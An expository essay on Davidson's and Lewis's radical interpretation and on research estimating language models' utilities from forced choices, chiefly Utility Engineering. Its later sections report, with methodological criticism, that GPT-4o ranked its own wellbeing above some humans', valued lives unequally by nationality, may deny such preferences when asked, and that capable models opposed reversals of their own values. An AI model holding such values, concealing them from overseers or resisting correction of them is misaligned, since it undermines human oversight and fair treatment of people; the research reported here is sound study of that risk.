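Take the job applicant from the earlier example, and call her Karla. Getting the job had desirability 3 and not getting it −1, so her degree of belief that she would get it was 0.25. But the interpreter has to work out the desirabilities from the ranking too, and other numbers do just as well. For every sentence X, let:

P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + 0.1 × des(X)]

des′(X) = des(X) / [1 + 0.1 × des(X)]

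The table compares the "cautious" reading of Karla, which uses the original numbers, with the "hopeful" reading, which uses the new ones. It adds a sentence about rain, which she doesn't care about either way.

| Sentence | Cautious: belief | Cautious: desirability | Hopeful: belief | Hopeful: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will get the job | 0.25 | 3 | 0.325 | 2.31 |
| I will not get the job | 0.75 | −1 | 0.675 | −1.11 |
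| It will rain tomorrow | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

On the hopeful reading, Karla thinks the job more likely but wants it less. Her probability for the job rises by the same factor as its desirability falls, so their product is still 0.75. The new probabilities add up as they should, and Jeffrey's formula still holds. The ranking is also the same, because des′ is higher whenever des is higher, provided that no sentence has a desirability of −10 or less. The interpreter therefore can't work out which reading is right from Karla's preferences, however complicated the sentences she ranks.

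The readings disagree about which event she thinks is more likely, as well as about how confident she is. She thinks rain is more likely than getting the job on the cautious reading, and less likely on the hopeful one.

Any constant, positive or negative, would work in place of 0.1, as long as it doesn't give some sentence a negative probability. If the worst news Karla can imagine has desirability −5 and the best has 10, the constant can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.2, and her degree of belief in getting the job can be anywhere between 0.175 and 0.4. The further apart the best and worst news are, the narrower these ranges become. If desirability is unlimited in both directions, the constant must be 0, and the ranking fixes her beliefs exactly. If only the good news is unlimited, small positive constants still work.

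Karla's preferences fix some of her beliefs even without this assumption. Her degree of belief in rain stays at 0.3 because she is neutral about rain. If she wants two sentences equally, both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the more likely one stays more likely. This is why Jeffrey's test worked for the red and blue boxes.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, make the stronger claim that the ranking leaves open which of two sentences Karla thinks more likely whenever the sentences are logically independent, she isn't nearly neutral about either, and she doesn't nearly rule either out. In their example, one sentence combines a successful career for Karla with snow in London, and the other combines the same career with snow in Copenhagen. But if Karla doesn't care where it snows, and her career doesn't depend on it, she wants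 the two equally, and Jeffrey's test can settle which she thinks more likely. The problem arises for sentences she wants to different degrees, which still covers a great many of her beliefs.

### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine the claim that the physical facts settle what everyone believes, wants and means. Davidson and the American philosopher David Lewis seem to offer a way to defend it. An imagined interpreter knows every physical fact about Karla, including how she is disposed to choose. If the interpreter could deduce her attitudes from those facts, nobody could be physically just like her, in the same surroundings, and have different attitudes. A representation theorem is supposed to make the deduction possible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways: it doesn't settle what the agent believes, it demands too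 much of the agent, or it needs information that the interpreter can't get.

Under Jeffrey's theorem, preferences do not fix a unique set of degrees of belief, and this affects how an interpreter assigns meanings. Suppose the interpreter takes Karla to hold a sentence true when her degree of belief in it is above 0.5. Two sets of degrees may fit her preferences equally well, one giving 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to another, and the other reversing them. An interpreter who wants most of what she holds true to come out true will translate her differently depending on which set they use. Davidson's unified theory uses degrees of belief rather than a cut-off, but that helps only if the degrees are settled. The problem is smallest for plain observation sentences that the speaker hardly cares about, and larger for sentences the speaker hopes or fears are true.

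Assuming unlimited desirability would solve the problem, but it is a strong assumption about Karla. However good a piece of news is, there would have to be news that is better by any amount you like. The assumption also leads to the St Petersburg paradox. In this game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 to the game's expected value, so the total is infinite, and Karla should give up anything she owns to play. Some decision theorists conclude that unlimited desirability is irrational. Even if it isn't, it is a strange thing to require of anyone who has beliefs.

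In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage had found a different way to get a single set of probabilities. He assumed that an agent has preferences among all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states of the world. These include "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two constant acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many. Suppose Karla thinks there is a small chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. A constant act would have to give her the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act, and Karla may have no preference about it. The theorist also chooses which states and consequences to include, and the physical facts don't show whether Karla divides up her options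 in the same way.

Richard Bradley proposed a repair in 1998 that adds preferences among conditionals. Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of dinners would show which conditional she would rather have true. Davidson's interpreter could at least show her the sentences, but would first have to know her word for "if". Bradley's "if" isn't truth-functional, so the interpreter can't identify it with the test for "not both". They would need to know Karla's beliefs to identify the word, and they can't find out those beliefs without it.

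James Joyce proposed the most direct repair in 1999, adding comparisons of belief as a second basic attitude. If Karla is more confident of rain than of getting the job, the hopeful reading is wrong. With enough such comparisons, only one set of numbers fits. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the physical facts don't reveal these comparisons any more directly than they reveal beliefs.

The objection has less force against Davidson, who wasn't trying to reduce attitudes to physical facts. His interpreter could record that Karla thinks one sentence is more likely to be true than another without understanding either sentence, just as the interpreter already records which one she would rather have true. The interpreter would need a way to tell the two attitudes apart, since Karla might pick a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. Davidson would also have to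 give up the idea that preferences are enough.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the trilemma doesn't apply to Lewis, because Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, and everyday psychology defines them by their typical causes and effects. The right interpretation is the one that fits those roles best. The roles include how people respond to what they see and hear, and how they would have acted if they had seen or heard something else. Preferences are only part of this, so they don't have to settle beliefs by themselves.

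Elliott also distinguishes a decision theory from a theorem about it. Karla's preferences agree with Jeffrey's theory if at least one set of beliefs and desirabilities fits them. The theorem needs much more, including uncountably many propositions. Rabinowicz had pointed out that no language has that many sentences, which is a problem for Davidson because he replaced propositions with sentences. But Lewis has no reason to think that Karla must satisfy the extra conditions to have beliefs. Elliott thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from these theorems. The theorems give a unique answer only under unrealistic conditions, which suggests that even a perfectly rational agent's preferences don't usually determine her beliefs.

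Elliott therefore agrees with Hattiangadi and Stefánsson about what preferences alone can determine, but denies that this is a problem for Lewis. It is a problem for Davidson's official account, in which the interpreter derives degrees of belief from preferences before considering anything else.

Lewis still needs something to break the tie between the two readings of Karla. Asking how she would choose if she learned something new doesn't help, because if she updates in the standard way on both readings when the interviewer praises her, they again predict the same choices. Lewis expected ties, and he added what Elliott calls principles of humanity, which are presumptions about what a person can intelligibly believe and want. For example, we shouldn't interpret anyone as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud. We should also attribute to people attitudes that would be reasonable for someone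 who has lived their life. If the employer has told Karla that she is one of four equally strong candidates, 0.25 is a reasonable degree of belief, and 0.325 would need explanation.

The philosopher Robert Williams has a similar idea, in which the interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the person most responsive to reasons. This kind of charity is *substantive*, meaning that it concerns what is worth believing and wanting as well as whether the person's attitudes are consistent. It could rule out what Williams calls "bubble" interpretations, in which someone cares about nothing beyond their immediate surroundings and is nearly certain that nothing happens outside them. But it is less useful for choosing between two sensible interpretations. There is nothing odd about wanting a job to degree 2.31 rather than 3, and if Karla knows little about the other candidates, either degree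 of belief would be reasonable.

Elliott also questions whether choices reveal preferences. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To find out how he ranks carrying on and stopping, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if Karl discovered that he couldn't, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice would then be the opposite of his actual preference, because losing an option changed his beliefs. The same can happen in any experiment where subjects learn something about the situation from the options they are given.

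### Agents who break the rules

Karla has so far been perfectly consistent. Davidson conceded in his 1995 essay that the formal theory would be true only of perfect logicians and does not cover inconsistency. An interpreter of real people has to make up for this with "large doses" of charity.

In another essay, Davidson describes someone choosing between three houses to rent: a large one for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 and a small one for $600. They prefer the large house to the medium one because the extra cost is fairly small, and the medium to the small for the same reason. But they prefer the small house to the large one, because a $400 difference is big enough to matter. As with the earlier cycle of wine, chocolate and cinema ticket, no desirabilities fit these preferences.

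An interpreter might first look for a mistake. Davidson walked into his neighbours' house in Princeton, which was a mirror image of his own. He accepted a drink from the neighbour's wife, whom he took to be visiting, and supposed that his own wife had rearranged the furniture. Most of what he did made sense given one false belief, that he was at home, though someone who didn't know he believed this might have thought him very confused. He admitted that he had kept the belief longer than his own standards of evidence allowed. The tenant may have made a simpler mistake, such as misreading one of the rents.

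The interpreter could also describe the options more finely. In Davidson's imagined conversation, the tenant explains that they prefer the small house to the large one only when the medium one isn't available. If "the large house when the medium one is available" and "the large house when it isn't" are different options, there is no inconsistency. Davidson admitted that he might have trouble saying what was irrational about this. But an interpreter who always redescribes the options can make any choices consistent, and then consistency is no longer evidence for anything. Some apparent conflicts are better explained by the person changing their mind. Davidson's theory applies to a person at one time, so a preference from Monday needn't fit one from Friday.

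If none of this works, the interpreter can treat one of the preferences as a lapse. Dropping any one of the tenant's three preferences leaves a consistent ranking, but which house ranks first depends on which preference the interpreter drops. Further choices may show which one doesn't fit the rest. If they don't, the inconsistency adds an indeterminacy to the one that Karla's consistent ranking already had.

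Davidson thought that we can make sense of lapses in rationality only against a background of consistency. We identify a desire partly by how it fits with a person's other desires and beliefs, so the more irrational we take someone to be, the less clear it is what any of their attitudes are. He gave no fixed list of rules that a thinker must obey. Lewis likewise held that everyday psychology expects only "near-enough" rationality. As Elliott explains, the best interpretation on this view doesn't make people as rational as possible, because everyday psychology allows for ordinary mistakes.

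This is a good answer to the complaint that decision theory is too demanding to describe real people. But Lewis didn't say exactly how near is near enough. Jeffrey's proof covers only agents who fully meet its conditions, so an interpreter can't use it to judge how far to trust the numbers for someone who nearly meets them.

### Grams and ounces

In his 1980 essay, Davidson pointed out that more than one theory of what a speaker's words mean can fit the evidence, if the interpreter makes matching changes to the beliefs they attribute to the speaker. He thought this was no more troublesome than being able to weigh things in grams or in ounces.

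The comparison works when two interpretations record the same facts in different ways, for example when one multiplies every desirability in the other by ten. Davidson applied it more widely. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that when several theories account for a person's behaviour equally well, Davidson thinks each captures everything there is to capture, not that we lack the evidence to choose between them.

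This kind of harmless choice is easy to confuse with a shortage of evidence, but more evidence cannot settle it. No further weighing could show that grams were right and ounces wrong. By contrast, if a speaker says "es regnet" while it is snowing, either the speaker is mistaken or the words mean that it is snowing. Both interpretations fit equally well that day, but what the speaker says on the next rainy day could show which is right.

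Davidson recognised that the comparison with units also has limits. He noted that if "longer than" failed to be transitive in even one case, the whole theory of measuring length would be false. But we don't conclude from the tenant's preferences that nobody has desires.

The two readings of Karla are a harder case. As with grams and ounces, a formula converts one into the other, and no preference favours either. But converting grams to ounces never changes which of two parcels is heavier, whereas switching readings reverses whether Karla thinks rain or getting the job is more likely. If the only real facts are those on which the readings agree, there is no fact about which she thinks is more likely.

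Byrne responds by suggesting that when interpretations tie, the interpreter should report that it is indeterminate what the person believes. Two physically identical people in identical surroundings would then always get the same interpretation, so the physical facts could still settle the mental ones. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson agree that some beliefs are indeterminate, such as beliefs about what counts as a heap. But they assume there is often a fact about which of two things Karla thinks more likely. If there is, an interpretation that calls it indeterminate is wrong about her.

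They are right about any theory that uses only preferences. People often have definite opinions of this kind, and there is other evidence about them, such as what the employer told Karla about the other candidates. Their argument has less force against Davidson's general view of indeterminacy, which concerns what all the evidence together leaves undecided. Davidson used the events that cause people's beliefs later, when he interpreted their words. An interpreter could use those events earlier, to help work out how confident Karla is, but would then no longer be inferring her beliefs from her preferences alone.

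## Estimating a language model's utilities from forced choices

Davidson's interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings together. Researchers who study language models usually estimate only a model's preferences, and assume that the model understands their questions as they do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put thousands of forced choices to each of 23 language models and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The larger models gave surprisingly consistent answers, and the team concluded that these models have values in a meaningful sense.

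The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024, so the figures are for an earlier generation. Other researchers have since applied the method to newer models.

### From sentences to choice frequencies

Mazeika's team started with 500 sentences, each describing something that might happen. Some are about the world, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Others are about "you", such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Each prompt presents two of the sentences as observations about the state of the world, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B".

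These answers are scenario choices, one of the three grades of evidence, because the model picks between described outcomes and gets neither. Mazeika and colleagues call them stated preferences because they ask the model directly what it prefers.

The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times with each sentence first. They sampled every answer independently, so a model couldn't stay consistent by looking at its earlier answers. If it picked the kayak in 14 of the 20 answers, they recorded a preference of 0.7 for the kayak. A model sometimes answers "A" whichever sentence is labelled A. Because the researchers used both orders equally, its preference is then 0.5, which they treat as indifference.

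Five hundred sentences make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965 pairs, or roughly 7 per cent. They first paired each sentence with two others at random and made a rough estimate of all the utilities. They then added pairs in batches of 500, mostly pairs of sentences that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and estimated the utilities again after each batch.

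Researchers learn more from comparing options that the model values about equally. If a model ranks a fall in poverty far above a job as a fry cook, asking it to compare the two will probably add nothing, just as a match between the best and worst players in a chess club hardly changes anyone's rating. With fewer options, researchers can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios about education and asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

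### The Thurstonian model

To turn the frequencies into utilities, Mazeika's team used a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility varies from one choice to the next. Under this model, the respondent makes each choice as if drawing a utility for each option from a bell curve with that option's mean and variance, then picking the option with the higher number.

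If the two draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The respondent picks x over y whenever the difference is positive, so:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies to the left of z. If the two means are equal, the formula gives Φ(0), which is 0.5.

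Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1.2, a coffee mug has a mean utility of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference between the means is 0.8. The variances add up to 0.64, and the square root of that is also 0.8. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1, so the probability of picking the kayak is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If both variances were 1.28 and the means stayed the same, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 0.69.

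A third outcome, a pencil, has a mean of −0.4 and the same variance of 0.32. The model should pick the mug over the pencil 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over the pencil Φ(2), or about 98 per cent, of the time. The researchers can make this last prediction without comparing the kayak with the pencil, and then test it. If the model were indifferent between those two, no means and variances could fit all three results.

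The researchers had to estimate a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers in all. A computer adjusts these numbers until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a simpler version that fixes every variance at 1. The probability then depends only on the difference between the means, divided by √2, so an 84 per cent preference always corresponds to a difference of about 1.4.

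This method estimates the gap in utility between two options from how inconsistently the model chooses between them. If a model picks the kayak over the mug 20 times out of 20, and the mug over the pencil 20 times out of 20, we learn the order of the three but very little about the gaps between them. This is another reason to concentrate on close pairs, where the model's answers are more likely to vary.

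*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used the model's probabilities for the two answers directly, without sampling, so a large variance describes a pattern in these probabilities. It needn't mean that the model's desire for a kayak changes over time. A person who chooses differently on Monday and Tuesday may want different things on the two days, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt simply because it samples each answer from the same probabilities.

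### How well the utilities fit

To test the fit, Mazeika's team used random pairs that they had held out, meaning that they hadn't used them to estimate the utilities. A prediction counts as correct if the outcome with the higher mean is the one the model picked more often. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random answers. Mazeika and colleagues give these results for GPT-4o:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
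|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers going to the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Probability that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

Random answers score above 50 per cent on the first measure because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. A cycle is a set of preferences that no ranking fits, like the tenant's preferences among the three houses.

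Consistency increased with general ability, which the researchers measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The correlation between MMLU scores and the accuracy of the fitted utilities was 0.76. Preference cycles became rarer as scores rose, and their probability was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

No utility function fits GPT-4o's choices exactly. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a cycle rate of 2.5 per cent implies about half a million cycles. The representation theorems of Ramsey and Jeffrey require preferences to have no cycles. The result is closer to Lewis's "near-enough" rationality, with the advantage that the researchers measured how near it is.

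Later studies have found similar consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the Thurstonian fit on sets of 136 to 168 outcomes and reached a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4 per cent. It also checked whether the fitted utilities rose with the number of people or animals saved. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles when choosing among questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site.

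Accuracy on random pairs can be high even when preferences among similar outcomes are disordered. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes in small steps and found that models' preferences usually moved in the right direction overall. But the models averaged only 59.5 per cent on a stricter test, which required preferences to follow the order of the steps throughout. Most random pairs are easier because the two outcomes are further apart.

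### Activations, lotteries and free text

Mazeika's team also looked for utilities in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from the activations. A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, utilities from the probes predicted choices hardly better than chance. In much larger models, they predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

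So a large model's activations contain information about where an outcome ranks before the model has anything to compare it with. We would expect this if the model valued each outcome separately and then compared the values. But the probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it to choose. The activations for the asteroid sentence presumably also encode that it describes a disaster, and a probe could predict a low rank from that alone.

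Another test used lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0. The researchers estimated the lottery's utility from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the average of the utilities of its prizes. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0. Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to the average, with a correlation of −0.87 between score and error.

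The team then asked whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out has a utility of 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion if Bob works hard.

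This is good evidence that an outcome's utility depends partly on what the model expects to follow from it. The fitted utilities therefore reflect the model's beliefs as well as its desires. If Bob working hard has a high utility, the model may value hard work for its own sake, or it may value promotion and believe that hard work leads to it.

Finally, the researchers asked questions that a model could answer in its own words. For example, they asked which single painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They then compared its answer with the utilities they had already estimated for saving each painting. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility on more than 60 per cent of the questions.

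That is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from, and it shows that the ranking is not just a product of the "A" or "B" format. Mazeika and colleagues take it as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the danger to the paintings is hypothetical, so these are still choices about scenarios. They show that two ways of asking a model what it would prefer often give the same answer.

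### Exchange rates

The result that attracted most attention concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika's team used sentences about saving different numbers of people from terminal illness, and varied the people's country or religion. After estimating a utility for each sentence, they fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for that group. Because of the logarithm, each extra person adds less utility than the one before. Going from one person to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The researchers left out groups that the curve fitted badly.

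An exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one person from another. Suppose that a is 0.5 for two countries, X and Y, and that b is 1.15 higher for X. Rescuing N people from Y then has the same utility as rescuing one person from X when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, so ln(N) = 2.3 and N is about 10.

Because the logarithmic curve is flat, modest differences in utility produce large exchange rates. If every outcome has the variance of 0.32 used for the kayak and the mug, a rate of 10 corresponds to picking one person from X over one from Y about 93 per cent of the time, and a rate of 2 corresponds to doing so 67 per cent of the time. If the parameter a differs between the two countries, the rate also depends on how many people are involved, so a single figure can only summarise it.

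In the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist was worth about ten Christians. Pakistani lives ranked above Chinese lives, which ranked well above American ones. In a separate comparison, they varied how many years of healthy life different individuals would gain. GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems ranked above that of some people. They add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

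The researchers write that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life, which would be alarming if GPT-4o acted on such values. They calculated this ratio from its answers about pairs of sentences, and GPT-4o never had to decide whom to save. The calculation also relies on the distances between utilities, which are harder to establish than their order.

The same method produced results about other values:

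- On 150 proposals for American policy, most models had similar utilities, in line with earlier reports that language models lean to the left.
- In choices between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future much as people do, steeply at first and then more gradually.
- More capable models tended to give low utilities to outcomes in which they gained power through force.
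- They were also more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. They ask the models to compare people, companies and countries, and replace the Thurstonian model with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the chess rating system. The dashboard gives rankings but doesn't measure how coherent they are, so it doesn't show whether these models are at least as consistent as those the team tested in 2025.

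Some of the Center for AI Safety's questions elicit beliefs as well as desires. A model that picks which of two people it cares about more is expressing something like a desire, but when it picks which of them it trusts more to do the right thing, it is largely predicting how they will behave.

### Comparison with Davidson's procedure

*Utility Engineering* presents a model with two sentences and asks which state of the world it would rather have. This amounts to asking which sentence the model would rather have true, which is very close to Davidson's starting point. Davidson's interpreter collects the same kind of data by having a speaker sort cards, but the interpreter can't read the cards.

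Mazeika's team can read the sentences that describe the options, and assumes that the model understands them in the same way. This makes the experiment much easier, because the researchers don't need to find the model's word for "not", watch how its confidence in a sentence changes with the weather, or work out a theory of truth for its language. But they can't discover from fitting the utilities that the model understands a sentence differently than they do.

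GPT-4o has no body and can't go kayaking, so it might take "you" in the sentence about the kayak to mean a computer program, the Assistant character, or an imagined person who could use a kayak. A low utility might show that the model has little interest in kayaks, or that it took the sentence to be about a program with no use for one. Davidson's interpreter would have to consider both explanations, but a Thurstonian fit gives the same utility in either case.

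The researchers also rely on the model's understanding of "prefer". A model might rank outcomes by what a good assistant ought to prefer rather than by what it prefers itself, and its choices could be just as consistent.

The utilities also depend on the model's beliefs. The prompt calls the sentences "observations", which makes a utility much like Jeffrey's desirability, a measure of how welcome a piece of news would be. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this causes a problem when they compare models. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured.

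Jeffrey's formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two models agree that a world with a cure for cancer is 10 units better than a world without one. If a model's degree of belief that the cure exists is P, the news that it exists has desirability 10 × (1 − P). The news is therefore worth 9.9 to a model that gives the cure a probability of 0.01, but only 1 to a model that gives it a probability of 0.9. An experimenter who saw only these numbers might conclude that the second model hardly cares about cancer. Mazeika and colleagues say they found little distortion of this kind in practice.

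Davidson's interpreter could detect the difference by also asking about the negation. For the second model, the news that there is no cure would have desirability −9, and Jeffrey's formula would give a probability of 0.9. This calculation also needs a tautology to mark the neutral point. The 20 outcomes that Mazeika's team publish as examples include no tautology, and none is the negation of another. The researchers could easily add such sentences because they already know what "not" means in English.

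Their test of *implicit lotteries* comes closest to what Davidson wanted. An implicit lottery is an uncertain outcome whose probabilities the prompt doesn't give, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028. "A Democrat wins" amounts to a long "or" sentence about the party's possible candidates, so Jeffrey's averaging formula applies. The utility of a Democrat winning should be the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win.

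Suppose there are only two possible Democratic candidates. The first has a 0.3 chance of becoming president and a utility of 2, and the second has a 0.1 chance and a utility of 0. The utility of a Democratic win should be (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4, which is 1.5. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models came closer to such averages, with a correlation of −0.68 between MMLU score and error. They conclude that the models combine what they value with what they know about the world.

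To check the average, an experimenter needs to know the model's probabilities. If the experimenter assumes the wrong ones, a coherent model will seem to fail. If the experimenter allows any probabilities, a model will pass as long as it ranks a Democratic win between the best and worst candidates. Davidson would instead assume that the agent's attitudes are coherent and use the utilities of 2, 0 and 1.5 to infer that the agent thinks the first candidate is three times as likely to win as the second. An experimenter who infers the model's beliefs this way can't use the same three numbers to test its coherence, because the inference already assumes it.

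The Thurstonian model offers an estimate of the distances between utilities, which Davidson's interpreter lacks. The cautious and hopeful readings of Karla agree about all her preferences but disagree about these distances. On the cautious reading, getting the job is 3 times as far above neutral as not getting it is below, compared with only about 2.1 times on the hopeful reading. If Karla's choices varied enough to reveal these distances, we could use them to infer how likely she thinks she is to get the job. But this works only if the gaps that explain how reliably she chooses between options also measure how much more she wants one than the other. The Thurstonian model assumes this, and a good fit to her choices wouldn't prove it.

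### What a good fit shows

Mazeika and colleagues say their results challenge the view that a model's preferences are random or merely repeat biases in its training data. Their case against randomness is very strong, because random answers gave an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, and chance could not plausibly explain GPT-4o's 92 per cent over so many pairs.

Their case against mere repetition is based on how much the utilities explain. Separate biases might lead a model to favour one country or political party, but we wouldn't expect them to produce a single ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts, to average correctly over lotteries, or to agree with answers the model gives in its own words. The team argue that this structure and the evidence from probes point to value systems that emerge as models grow.

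They also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suggest that this is because developers train them on overlapping text. If so, the shared values probably come from the training data, which makes the contrast between the two less sharp. That doesn't mean the models lack values, since people also learn much of what they value from others.

The team also showed that developers can change a model's utilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles based on the American census. On questions held out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, so the effect of the training evidently extended beyond memorised answers.

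The accuracy figure shows only that one ranking of the 500 sentences correctly predicts, for about 92 per cent of random pairs, which sentence GPT-4o will usually pick when researchers ask in this way. It doesn't test the distances between the sentences' utilities. In the Thurstonian formula, the model is more likely to pick x than y exactly when x has the higher mean, regardless of the variances or the size of the gap. If researchers stretched or squeezed the scale but kept the order, the exchange rates would change and the accuracy would stay the same. To support the exchange rates, researchers need to show that the fit predicts how often a model picks each option, and that these frequencies measure how much the model values the options.

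Consistency also doesn't show that the model is ranking outcomes by preference. If a model always picked the longer sentence, its choices would contain no cycles and a utility function would fit them perfectly. Length can't explain GPT-4o's answers about cars and sums of money, because the model's choice changes with the amount of money. But ranking outcomes by what sounds responsible, or by what most people would say, could produce much the same pattern as ranking them by preference.

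It is also unclear whose preferences the ranking represents. To compare the models with politicians, the team told Llama 3.3 70B that it was Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders or another public figure, and estimated utilities from its answers. The utilities for Sanders and his ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can evidently produce well-organised utilities for many characters. The utilities it produces without such an instruction may likewise belong to the Assistant character.

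An interpretationist could accept much of this and still attribute desires, because the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers hadn't used to estimate them. If those choices are the Assistant's, then the Assistant may be what has the desires. But almost all the successful predictions are about answers to the same question, and we expect a desire to affect other behavior too.

*Do LLMs have desires*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that people show they value something by acting to get it, and that they work harder for things they value more. It argues that a choice between two sentences gives a model no chance to do this, because answering "A" takes no more work than answering "B" and neither answer brings about the outcome it stands for. A utility function could therefore predict every answer on the questionnaire without indicating how hard the model will work for the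 outcomes it ranks highest.

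## Whether the measured coherence belongs to the model or to the questions

The ranking that predicts about 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices comes from one question in one format, and the researchers averaged the answers before fitting any utilities. Another format might have produced a different ranking, or none. Averaging might have hidden either disorder in the answers or real preferences. Several teams have since varied the procedure to see how much of the coherence remains.

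### Position bias

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the question. On pairs where GPT-4o has no clear favourite, it tends to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends strongly to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows how this averaging affects the results for five invented models, each of which chooses between a kayak and a mug ten times in each order.

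| Invented model | Picks the kayak when it is option A | Picks the kayak when it is option B | Recorded preference for the kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants the kayak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Leans towards the kayak | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Leans towards the kayak and towards "A" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.7 |

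Averaging correctly prevents a model that always answers "A" from counting as wanting a kayak. But an experimenter who keeps only the last column can't tell that model from the coin-tossing model, or the fourth model from the fifth.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this loses little, because always answering "A" is how a model shows indifference when the format gives it no other way. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The "A" answers appeared at the sum in between, where we would expect a tie. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to many models' answers with and without averaging, and the utilities fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices much better.

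This is good evidence that position bias doesn't overwhelm strong preferences. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, because a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern whenever the bias was stronger than the preference.

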